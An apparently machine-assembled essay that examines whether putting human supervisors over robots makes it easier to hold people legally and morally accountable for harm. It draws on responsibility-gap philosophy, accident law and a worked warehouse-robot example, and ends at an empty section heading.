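# Does Human Oversight Make It Easier to Hold People Accountable for What Robots Do?

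## What it means to hold someone accountable for a robot

A robot is a machine that acts on the physical world under the control of software. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard for robotics terms, defines it as a "programmed actuated mechanism" (one with motors or similar moving parts) that has some autonomy to move around, handle things or position them. Robots weld car bodies, carry shelves around warehouses, hold instruments in operating theatres and drive taxis. They sometimes hurt people, and because a robot has no money or conscience, somebody else has to answer for the harm.

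Lawmakers and engineers often put a person in charge of watching a robot, with some means of correcting or stopping it. This is called human oversight, and the person is the supervisor, such as the safety driver in a test car or someone minding a packing line. Oversight is meant to improve safety, but people also want it for a legal reason. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes the intuition behind many recent laws that if a machine makes a mistake, a human should be there to step in, put things right and "absorb the responsibility".

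Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) remark in *Humans in the Loop* that regulators are tempted to put a human in an automated system partly because that person is identifiable. They list nine reasons for putting a person there, from catching errors to saving jobs, and one is to make sure that somebody is liable. They think this can be fair if the person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A doctor who reads a program's recommendation and then makes up her own mind probably meets these conditions, but many supervisors don't.

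A supervisor without those things may still take the blame, a position Elish (2019) calls a "moral crumple zone." Crootof and colleagues give the example of the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another vessel in 2017, killing ten sailors. The ship had a new, error-prone steering system, and the captain had put it in manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards. The notice showing which station had control of the steering was so small that two helmsmen missed it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and later spent nearly half a billion dollars installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers. A ship's steering system isn't quite a robot, but Crootof and colleagues report that American judges also regularly blame the human in the loop for robot accidents.

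The dispute is partly about fairness to the supervisor and partly about everyone else, and the second part is more damaging to the common claim that oversight makes it easier to hold people accountable. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) summarises the work of Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, who argues that oversight rules for these algorithms tend to make flawed systems look legitimate while shielding the vendors and agencies behind them. If he is right, adding a supervisor can leave a victim with fewer responsible parties than before. Defenders of oversight worry about the opposite danger, a responsibility gap, in which a robot does harm and no person meets the conditions for being responsible.

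### Robots that follow rules and robots that learn

A programmed robot follows instructions that people wrote. If it stops whenever a light beam breaks, somebody chose that rule, and an expert can usually find it afterwards. A learning robot also relies on behaviour acquired from data. Engineers may have trained its camera system to recognise people from many labelled photographs, without anyone writing down what a person looks like. Many robots combine the two, with learned vision and hand-written speed limits.

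Blame usually depends on what someone could foresee. Marta Bo applies this to programmers of self-driving cars in a chapter of Gless and Whalen-Bridge's *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* (2024). A speed limit is fairly easy to code, but a duty to drive carefully is not, and Bo thinks a programmer could face criminal responsibility for a crash caused by bad algorithm design. If the algorithm was sound but somebody labelled the training data wrongly, she says, the programmer arguably could not foresee the error and did not control what the car did next. She leaves room for this to change as programmers learn more about how such systems fail.

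One way around the difficulty is to say that releasing an unpredictable robot among people is itself careless. The opening chapter of the same volume considers this reasonable when such robots first reach the market, but in the longer run prefers strict licensing and compensation that does not depend on proving negligence. A robot's ability to learn also makes the supervisor's job harder, because she has to anticipate the behavior of a machine that its makers cannot fully explain.

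### Forms of supervision

"Supervision" covers very different jobs. In the closest form, a person approves each action before the robot takes it, so if something goes wrong, the decision can be traced to her. In a looser form, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If she fails, it is by not stopping the robot, and the robot's speed determines how much time she had to step in.

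Remote assistance is an even looser form of oversight. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) describes it as information or advice that a distant person gives a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage. One of its examples is a car that stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to carry on. The automation does all the driving throughout. A remote driver, by contrast, steers or brakes in real time, and SAE International counts that person as a driver. Blaming the assistant is awkward because she normally joins in only when the car has detected a problem. If the car hits something it didn't detect, she may not have known there was anything to look at. Companies now treat remote assistance as skilled work.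 SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), for example, gives guidance on training and assessing the people who do it.

Finally, a robot may run with no supervision. People still chose to build and deploy it, but nobody is monitoring it when the harm occurs.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* makes a related division using computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute. In trivial monitoring, the machine produces its result whatever the human does. In other set-ups, the human contributes a single action at the end, or interacts with the machine repeatedly before it reaches a result. The paper concludes that the legal status and safety of these set-ups vary greatly. A person's job title alone doesn't settle which set-up applies, because an approver who says yes to everything is in effect only monitoring. Tech Policy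 Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* warns of reviewers who stay responsible on paper while relying too heavily on the machine.

### The driving levels

The most developed vocabulary for this comes from cars, and the later court cases depend on it. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels according to how the human and the system divide the driving.

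| Level | What the automation does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, supervises, takes over at once when necessary |
| 3 | Does all the driving, in limited conditions | Stays ready to take over on request |
| 4 | Does all the driving and deals with its own failures, in limited conditions | Has no driving duty |
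| 5 | The same, wherever a typical human could drive | Has no driving duty |

The handover is the moment when control passes from the robot to the supervisor. At Level 2, the driver must notice for herself that she needs to take over. At Level 3, the car issues a request, but the request may come late or the person may not respond. The National Law Review notes that both the manufacturer and the human may then face liability, and that some carmakers have backed away from Level 3 for this reason.

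Two features of the scheme cause confusion in arguments about blame. First, the level records what the manufacturer designed the system to do, so a Level 4 car on test remains Level 4 even while a safety driver supervises it and must intervene. Second, the scheme defines a person's role by what she is expected to do. Someone who has fallen asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still, in SAE International's terms, the user who should be ready to take over. A court can therefore learn from the levels what job the designers gave the human, but not whether she could do it. SAE International calls the levels technical rather than legal.

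### Who knows what, and who controls what

The supervisor is closest to the harm. She may see the worker step into the aisle, and she may have a stop button, but she usually cannot tell why the robot is doing what it does. She rarely chose the robot or the length of her shift.

The operating company puts the robot to work and usually employs the supervisor. It decides how many machines one person watches, how fast they run, what training the staff get and whether to switch a robot off after a near miss. It also hears about the near misses, but it usually cannot see inside the software.

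The manufacturer designs and sells the robot or its software. It picks the sensors and alarms, tests the product, writes the instructions and (for cars) sets the automation level. In principle it knows more than anybody about how the robot fails. Contracts can still limit its liability for injuries, which *Humans Outside the Loop* counts among the reasons why victims of AI products struggle to recover anything. The paper proposes moving liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. Software makers can also fall back on old excuses. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) revisits a list of them from twenty-five years earlier, which includes treating bugs as unavoidable and blaming the computer as though it were a moral agent.

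Programmers usually work for the manufacturer, but an individual programmer's position differs from the company's. Bo concedes that "the programmer" is a simplification, since developers, data labellers and component makers all contribute to the product. She also thinks the design of the dashboard or warning display arguably falls outside a programmer's duties. A confusing alarm may therefore be the manufacturer's fault without being the fault of any particular programmer.

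### The legal tools

Criminal guilt normally requires a prohibited act, a link between the act and the harm, and a blameworthy state of mind. Under the American Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws, a person commits negligent homicide if she causes a death by taking a substantial risk that she should have been aware of but wasn't. If she knew of the risk and recklessly took it anyway, the crime is manslaughter.

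Negligence in civil law is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused a loss. American courts often judge what is reasonable with a formula from the judge Learned Hand, under which omitting a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of the loss. Suppose a second minder costs £40,000 a year and would prevent, on average, one £1 million injury every twenty years. Then P × L is £50,000 a year, and a company that doesn't hire the minder is negligent. Htin points out that if a company buys a machine because it perceives what people cannot, the burden on a supervisor of checking its output approaches infinity, so under the formula failing to check is never negligent.

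A company is liable when an employee negligently injures someone in the course of the job, even if its managers did nothing wrong. This rule applies only if the employee was at fault. If she wasn't, the claimant must show fault in the company's own decisions.

Strict liability does not depend on anyone being careless. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm that a defective product causes, whether the defect is in the design, the making of the particular item, or missing warnings. The victim still has to prove the defect, which can be the hard part when the robot learned the behaviour that caused the harm.

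Comparative fault is the rule by which a court divides fault for one harm in percentages. If a victim's losses come to £500,000 and the court puts 10% on the supervisor, 60% on the operating company and 30% on the manufacturer, their shares are £50,000, £300,000 and £150,000. The company will usually end up paying the supervisor's £50,000 as well, as her employer. (Some places let the victim collect the whole sum from any one of them and leave the defendants to sort it out.)

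Regulatory penalties are fines, orders and lost licences. A regulator must show that a rule was broken, but often doesn't need to show that anyone was injured. It can also act against the company directly, as California police have been able to since July 2026 when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

### Four tests that can disagree

Legal responsibility has several purposes. Ulgen, in *A ‘Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach’ to Legal Responsibility for AI*, separates sanctions that punish the wrongdoer from those that compensate the victim and those that prevent a repeat. An arrangement may serve one purpose well and another badly, which is why "does oversight make someone accountable?" needs breaking up. There are four tests of accountability:

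1. Can anyone name a responsible person?
2. Can a claimant or prosecutor prove the case?
3. Did that person have enough knowledge and control to deserve it?
4. Does the burden reach someone able to pay and to prevent a repeat?

Suppose one minder in a warehouse watches six mobile robots on a bank of screens. A worker steps out from behind a rack, three metres in front of a robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second. The robot fails to detect him and breaks his leg.

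The minder is easy to identify because her name is on the rota, but it is harder to prove that she was at fault. A camera may show that she was looking at another screen, but the claimant also has to show that she could have prevented the injury, and the robot reached the worker in two seconds. If she divides her attention evenly among her six screens, there is a five in six chance that she was watching a different machine when he stepped out. Even if she was watching the right screen, she had to recognise the danger and press the button early enough for the robot to brake. She therefore had very little knowledge of the danger or control over the robot. She also can't pay compensation for the worker's leg, and if she is sacked, her replacement will have to watch the same six screens.

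The operating company seems easier to hold accountable. It chose to have one person oversee six robots, its own records show this, and it can change the ratio quickly. The manufacturer may be the right target if the detection system was defective, but proving that would probably require the robot's logs and an expert to interpret them. Even identifying an individual programmer to hold accountable is difficult.

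The tests agree when the minder has a single robot and is on her phone while its alarm sounds for fifteen seconds. She had both the knowledge and the control, and her employer will normally have to pay for her negligence if the victim is a visitor. If the victim is a fellow employee, a workers' compensation scheme may pay him without any finding of fault and, in many places, bar him from suing the employer. This makes payment reliable but leaves undecided who deserved to bear the burden. Strict product liability involves a similar trade-off, because manufacturers must pay for harm caused by a defect however careful they were.

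## Philosophical arguments about supervision and responsibility

A compensation scheme can pay for a warehouse worker's broken leg without anyone deciding who was to blame. Philosophers have mostly argued about blame, and whether anyone involved had enough knowledge and control to deserve it.

The warehouse minder is a good test of their arguments if she has a fair chance to stop the robot. Suppose that this time she is already looking at the right screen when the worker steps out. She still has less than the full two seconds, because the robot needs some distance to stop. If the worker is d = 3 metres away and the robot travels at v = 1.5 metres per second and brakes at a = 1.5 metres per second squared, she has d/v − v/(2a) = 1.5 seconds to act. In that time she must notice the worker, realise that the robot hasn't detected them, and press the button, after six hours of watching robots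 steer around people without her help.

### Matthias's argument for a gap

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among suitable alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operator gets this control from the manual, which sets out how the machine behaves. She answers for the results when the machine works as described, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't.
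3. A learning machine changes its behaviour as it works, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict it.
4. Often nobody can supervise the machine effectively either, because it has better information than a person or works too fast.
5. So for some of what these machines do, nobody had enough control to be responsible.

He adds that society won't give the machines up, because simpler ones can't do jobs like traffic control or planetary exploration.

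One of Matthias's examples is AIBO, the robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. He imagines a version that adjusts its own gait, learns that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. The parents only switched it on, and no engineer programmed it to gallop.

The third step is the weak one. Nobody could have predicted the gallop, but the engineers could have predicted that a robot free to change its gait would sooner or later move in a way they hadn't tested, and they could have capped its speed. Matthias half concedes this in a footnote about lifts that learn, where he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without proper warnings, but he calls that a different point. He also dismisses statistical knowledge because knowing how 97% of lifts perform guarantees nothing about a particular lift. But people are often held responsible for statistical risks.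 The organiser of a fireworks display can't know which rocket will topple over, but is still at fault for letting the crowd stand ten metres away.

He is more convincing about supervisors. He would say that a second and a half gives the minder no real control, which seems right. But he also calls supervision impossible "in principle or for economic reasons", which treats two different situations as one. In a remote clinic with no pathologist, nobody can check the diagnosis machine. In the warehouse, one person watches six robots because six people would cost more, and somebody at the operating company made that choice with plenty of time to think about it.

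Matthias doesn't think his argument applies to programmed robots. He says that someone who writes a program line by line controls every detail of the machine, and that any errors are the programmer's and can always be found and fixed. This is too hard on programmers. A warehouse robot may run code from hundreds of people, and a rule that passed every test can fail when low sun hits a sensor at an odd angle. Still, someone wrote that rule, and investigators can examine the decision and ask whether its author was careless.

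Whether a robot learned its behaviour or was programmed makes almost no difference to its supervisor, who has a second and a half to react either way. She loses control because of the robot's speed and her poor information. If learning reduces anyone's control, it is the manufacturer's. A programmed robot can therefore leave her just as helpless without creating a responsibility gap, because the people who wrote and approved the rule can still answer for it, although there is a danger that nobody will ask them to.

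Many robots fall in between, because their makers train them on data and then freeze the trained model before sale. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, most AI systems are static in this way, and developers can measure their weaknesses before anyone uses them. Matthias's argument is strongest for a machine that keeps learning while in use, since the version that hurts someone may differ from the version that passed the tests.

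### Sparrow and autonomous weapons

Much of the later debate has concerned weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft directed by an artificial intelligence that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. There is no targeting error. The AI may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge in this case.

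Sparrow thinks the programmers are at fault only if they were negligent, because they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes picks wrong targets, and a system that learns from experience can make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. It is more natural to hold the commanding officer responsible, because he accepted a risk when he sent the weapon out, like an officer who orders long-range artillery fire. Sparrow accepts this comparison for existing weapons, but not for weapons that really choose their own targets, since the officer's orders then influence the attack without determining it. He also thinks punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer.

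He also holds that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. Fighting without that responsibility, he says, treats the enemy like vermin. It follows that using such a weapon is wrong, because either nobody is responsible for the deaths or an officer is held responsible for something they couldn't control.

Sparrow's argument depends on there being machines independent enough to escape a commander's control but not independent enough to be responsible themselves. He compares them to child soldiers, but the comparison partly undermines his argument. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of recruiting children under fifteen and using them as soldiers, and the children's freedom to choose whom to shoot did not excuse him. He was convicted of putting them into combat rather than of each killing, but that is still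 a serious crime, and a commander who uses an unpredictable weapon could be guilty of something similar.

Sparrow thought that having a human approve each attack would solve the problem in the short to medium term. But he expected armies to drop the requirement because battles would come to move faster than people can decide and enemies would jam the link between the weapon and its overseer. Both worries look less speculative now. Homeland Security Newswire cites a June 2026 report that Ukrainian forces had used ten drones that, according to the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, lost their communications link and then found and attacked targets with onboard software. In July, a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently had no antenna through which an operator could have stopped it.

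Sparrow also points out that even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on a computer to identify which icons on his display are enemies. If the computer gets one wrong, his approval doesn't show that he knew what he was approving. The same problem arises outside war, as when the warehouse minder depends on whichever camera view the system shows her.

### The legal version of the gap

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), a joint report with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds. It argues that an operator commits a war crime only if he deploys the weapon intending a crime, such as killing civilians. Programmers and manufacturers rarely intend or even foresee the attack, and when several people gave the robot the equivalent of orders, each can blame the others.

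Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime. This doctrine is hard to apply to robots. A robot has no criminal intent, so strictly speaking there is no crime for the commander to prevent, and he can't punish a machine. The doctrine also requires that he knew about the danger or had alarming information that should have made him investigate, and it isn't clear whether one robot's past attack on civilians would count as such information about every robot of the same model. He must also have had effective control over the robot, which he may lose if the weapon acts too fast or its radio link breaks.

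Victims could try suing for money instead, but in the United States the military has immunity for policy choices, combat activities and harm abroad. Contractors who built a weapon to precise government specifications usually share that immunity. After the warship USS Vincennes shot down the civilian airliner Iran Air Flight 655, courts applied the combat exception and barred the passengers' heirs from suing. Even without immunity, a civilian's death doesn't prove that the weapon was defective, because the laws of war permit some incidental civilian deaths. Human Rights Watch also considers a no-fault fund inadequate, since it would pay victims without condemning anyone.

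The immunities don't carry over to a warehouse, and neither does the need to prove intent, because a civil claimant there only has to show carelessness or a defect. The accountability gap is therefore wider in the military than in ordinary settings. Two of the report's observations do carry over. First, Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision is so limited that the supervisor is "effectively 'out of the loop'", so a weapon whose gunner has a second and a half to veto a shot could count as fully autonomous. Second, after the first near miss, an operating company can no longer claim that it had no reason to look into the danger.

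Governments haven't settled how much supervision is enough. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive updated within 90 days to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, raising concerns about any revision that would curtail human judgment. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill that would require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility".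 That wording at least ties responsibility to what the design makes possible, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't say what the required judgment would look like.

Pentagon practice is looser still. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The Pentagon also wants a path to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), and planners now have near-term deadlines, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines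 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

States at the United Nations agreed in November 2026 to spend two years developing an international instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it will be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three organisations had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, listing the erosion of accountability among their reasons.

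### Meaningful human control

The best-developed case for human control comes from Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from a theory that Matthias also drew on, by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people control their actions if the way they decide responds to reasons and is genuinely their own. Matthias concluded that humans lose control of learning machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask what a whole system of people and machines would need in order for humans to keep it, and they give two conditions:

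- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: its actions lead back to at least one human, in design or operation, who understands what the system can do and understands that others may rightly blame her for its effects.

Neither condition requires a stop button. A person can be ready to press one even though the system tracks nobody's reasons, and a robot that nobody is watching could in principle meet both conditions.

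The warehouse robot fails the tracking condition. The people who set it up all wanted it to avoid hitting anyone, but its sensors missed a man and it hit him. A robot that slowed down at every blind corner would have done what they wanted more reliably, whether or not a minder was watching. The minder is the wrong person to look to for the tracing condition. She knows that robots can hurt people, but perhaps not that this one misses people who step out from behind racks. A safety engineer who approved the speed and the floor plan may well have known. If nobody knew, the company should not have been running the robot.

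Tracking does not settle how to weigh competing reasons, such as the operating company's wish to move parcels quickly and the worker's wish to avoid injury. Tracing requires only one person, so a company might satisfy it on paper by training one engineer and getting her signature. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms for disaster response, Longo (2026) similarly warns that organisations turn principles such as meaningful human control into audit trails and checklists, which may demonstrate control without supporting anyone's judgment. In his view, people involved in design and review, as well as in operation, must be able to understand, contest and answer for what the system does.

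Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that somebody must be responsible for every act in a war. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer to accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do, even with no other causal link to it. They call this "blank check" responsibility. In exchange for the prestige of a high office, the volunteer gives up some control over her own future.

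This answers part of Sparrow's complaint, because an officer who knowingly accepted the risk has less reason to call the result unfair. It doesn't help much with the minder. Her employer could put the same promise in her contract, but she has no prestige to gain, may need the job, and can't reduce the risk she has signed for. A director who signed, by contrast, could refuse to run the robots until someone slowed them down. It also isn't obvious that a promise can create guilt. A stranger who offers to serve a burglar's sentence is still not guilty of the burglary. The arrangement Champagne and Tonkens describe seems closer to a guarantee, which is mostly symbolic unless the guarantor has money and power.

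### The supervisor as crumple zone

Elish thinks that in practice the blame often falls on whoever was nearest. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of those behind it. She also calls these operators "liability sponges." Operators can end up in this position without anyone planning it, through the structure of the system and the way the press reports an accident.

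One of her main examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they switched off pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. It later came out that clogged filters had been causing trouble for weeks while managers kept the reactor running.

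Elish writes that the operators' actions "led to the accident and exacerbated its severity", but she objects to how the blame was shared out. The people who designed the control room and the managers who put off repairs had at least as much influence over the outcome. She finds the same pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, and fears that safety drivers, like the one in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, will be blamed in the same way.

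Her cases are persuasive as illustrations, but she chose them because they fit, so they can't show how often this happens. Later experiments test whether people blame the nearest human.

When a robot injures someone, its supervisor may be blamed even if she had only a second and a half to press the stop button. The incident form will probably have a box for "operator action", where someone will write that she failed to press it. Nobody else in the building pressed it either, but her failure looks like a cause because pressing it was her job. The short time she had to act would do more to explain the injury. Naming a supervisor in advance can therefore make accountability worse if the investigator stops once she has been identified.

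### Many hands

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum gives another reason why investigators stop too early. Her list of old excuses for software failures also includes the problem of many hands, a phrase from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who wrote about responsibility in government. When many people build and run a system, the person whose action led directly to the harm often did not make the important decisions, so nobody fits the usual picture of a culprit. Her main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after several failings in its software, testing and complaint handling.

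Matthias describes cases where nobody had enough control, whereas Nissenbaum describes cases where many people had some control and each can truthfully say that acting differently would not have changed the result.

The warehouse shows how that can happen. Suppose the minder needs three seconds to notice, understand and act. An engineer set the robot's speed and a planner laid out the racks. If the engineer had chosen one metre per second instead of 1.5, the minder would have had about 2.7 seconds. If the planner had cleared the corner, so that the worker came into view when the robot was 4.5 metres away, she would have had 2.5. Neither change alone would have given her enough time, but both together would have given her nearly 4.2 seconds, and the worker would probably have been unhurt. On these figures, the engineer and the planner can each correctly say that their own decision made no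 difference.

The excuse doesn't work for the operating company if it employs them both, because the company could have made both changes. This is a strong reason to look at organisations as well as individuals. The reason is weaker when the people involved work for different firms, for example if the manufacturer fixes the top speed and the customer lays out the racks, and each assumes that the other has allowed for a margin. Nissenbaum's remedies include clear standards of care and strict liability for the producers of defective consumer software. She also wants to keep the duty to compensate separate from accountability, so that paying compensation doesn't end the inquiry into what went wrong.

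### Is there a gap at all?

Several philosophers think that Matthias and Sparrow invented or exaggerated the problem. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that Sparrow relies on an idea that makes no sense, that a weapon can make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. According to the paper, the machine is responsible if its decisions are genuine, and otherwise the people behind it are. But small children and dogs seem to make real choices without being fully responsible, so these may not be the only two options.

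In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues that a commander does have control over whether a robot causes harm, because she decides whether to send it, even if it then makes choices of its own. This fits the warehouse rather well. The manager who put six robots under one minder could have prevented the injury on any morning that year, while the minder had only a second and a half to act. Control in this sense isn't sufficient for blame, though. The manager must also have been able to foresee the danger, so one who could not have known that the robots missed people at corners may still have an excuse.

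In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard (2021) argues that the responsibility gap appears only because people treat responsibility as a single thing. He distinguishes whether an act reflects on someone's character, whether she can be asked for her reasons, and whether others may sanction her. He says our practices are flexible enough to cope with new machines. On his approach, the manager can owe an explanation for the staffing even if no one is guilty. That helps, but a prosecutor still needs a guilty individual and may not find one.

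Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that those who believe in the gap need to say precisely when it arises and why it would be so bad. He finds their main worries, about bad consequences and the ethics of war, unconvincing. His challenge has some force in the warehouse case. If strict liability pays the worker, and the cost persuades the company to slow its robots, it is harder to say what is missing when nobody is to blame. But the worker may also want to know why it happened and whether anyone is sorry, and money doesn't provide that. A fine may not change much either if the company can treat it as a running cost.

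In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) propose a way to address the responsibility gap. They reject both the view that it cannot be closed and the view that it is nothing new, and they distinguish four kinds of gap.

| Gap | What is missing | The minder with two seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame or punishment | She doesn't deserve it; a manager who knew about the danger might |
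| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part to others | She can say what she saw, but not why the robot kept going |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to citizens | Hardly arises in a private warehouse, but would in a public hospital |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties beforehand and can carry them out | She knows her duty and can't do it; the planners may not realise they have one |

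The last row matters most for the worker. Blaming someone after the injury does not lengthen the second and a half, and a company can leave it unchanged while satisfying everyone about its paperwork. Closing one gap may also widen another, since managers who expect prosecution may become less willing to explain what they knew.

### When supervision makes someone responsible

An employer can use a rota to identify who was supervising a robot. But that supervisor is responsible for an injury only if several other conditions are met, and most of them depend on other people.

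The supervisor needs enough time to intervene. In the warehouse, d/v − v/2a must be longer than a real person takes to notice, understand and act after hours in which nothing has happened, not just longer than a fresh volunteer takes to respond to an expected signal. The operating company can calculate the available time before it starts the robots, so if the supervisor never had enough, that is evidence against the company.

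The supervisor also needs to know what to look for. Having the worker on her screen isn't enough if robots nearly always detect workers and she has no sign that this one hasn't. She must know how the robot fails, or have a warning that she can trust and understand. A manufacturer that knows about a blind spot and leaves it out of the training manual deprives her of that knowledge, and can hardly blame her afterwards.

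The minder must also have real power to stop the robot, which requires more than a working button. If the company disciplines minders for halting the line without good cause, she doesn't have the free choice that Matthias's first premise requires, and she may have learned to hesitate for half a second. Agreeing in advance to take the blame doesn't fix any of these problems unless the person agreeing can change the speed, the staffing or the decision to use the robots.

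Even with all this, she is to blame only if she then does the job carelessly. Responsible supervisors can make reasonable mistakes.

Having only two seconds to react does not always excuse the minder. Fischer and Ravizza allow responsibility to be traced to an earlier moment, so a drunk driver can be to blame for a crash he was too drunk to avoid. Suppose the minder saw at the start of her shift that the robot's front camera was cracked, had the authority to take it off the floor, and sent it out anyway because she didn't want to fill in the form. Although she couldn't have stopped the robot at the corner, she could have taken it off the floor at any time that morning.

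## Models of how liability changes what supervisors and makers do

Suppose a minder sends out a robot with a cracked camera and it injures someone. Economists who study accident law ask whether the prospect of paying damages would have led her, her employer or the manufacturer to prevent the injury, rather than whether she deserves blame. To them, a liability rule works if it leads each party to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it averts. Learned Hand's formula makes the same comparison, but economists apply it to everyone involved, before any accident happens. They also consider how much people use a dangerous machine, since a robot that makes twice as many trips will hurt roughly twice as many people.

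Supervision complicates this because two parties can prevent the same injury. The manufacturer can build a robot that makes fewer errors, and the supervisor can catch more of the errors it makes. If one of them pays for all the harm, liability gives the other no reason to spend money on preventing it.

### A worked example

Suppose a delivery robot makes an error on one trip in 1,000, and each uncaught error costs £100,000. The supervisor catches 60% of errors, so the expected harm is 0.001 × 0.4 × £100,000 = £40 a trip. The manufacturer could halve the errors for £9 a trip. The supervisor could raise her catch rate to 80% for £8 a trip, perhaps through shorter shifts or a better screen. The example leaves out wages.

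| Precautions taken | Expected harm | Cost of precautions | Total per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | £40 | £0 | £40 |
| Manufacturer's only | £20 | £9 | £29 |
| Supervisor's only | £20 | £8 | £28 |
| Both | £10 | £17 | £27 |

Taking both precautions is the cheapest option, but only by a small margin. Each saves £20 on its own but only £10 once the other is in place.

Now suppose the manufacturer bears 33% of the losses, the share of fault that a Florida jury assigned to Tesla over a fatal crash, and that this share stays the same whatever the manufacturer does. Halving the errors saves it at most 33% of £20, or £6.60, so it doesn't spend the £9. The other 67% falls on the supervisor, or in practice on the operating company that employs her. Raising the catch rate saves that side £13.40, so it spends the £8. The total is £28 a trip, £1 of which is wasted.

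If the supervisor can't do any better than 60%, the total stays at £40 a trip when it could have been £29, a waste of £11. Making the supervisor's side pay is therefore most expensive when it is also least fair to her, because she could not have done better. Experiments are needed to find out how often supervisors are in that position.

Changing the percentages wouldn't fully solve this problem. Once the supervisor catches 80% of errors, the manufacturer's £9 precaution saves only £10, so the manufacturer must bear at least 90% of the losses for it to be worthwhile. Once the manufacturer has halved the errors, the supervisor's side must bear at least 80% of the losses for its £8 precaution to be worthwhile. Those shares add up to 170%, so no fixed split of the losses makes both precautions worthwhile.

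In practice, though, liability shares aren't fixed. A court blames a manufacturer because it thinks the robot should have been better, so it might not blame the maker of a better one. If spending the £9 would clear the manufacturer altogether, and the supervisor can't improve, the manufacturer avoids paying 33% of £40, or £13.20, so the improvement is worth making. An all-or-nothing test like this can give the manufacturer more reason to improve the robot than a fixed percentage does.

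### Making the manufacturer pay when everyone else was careful

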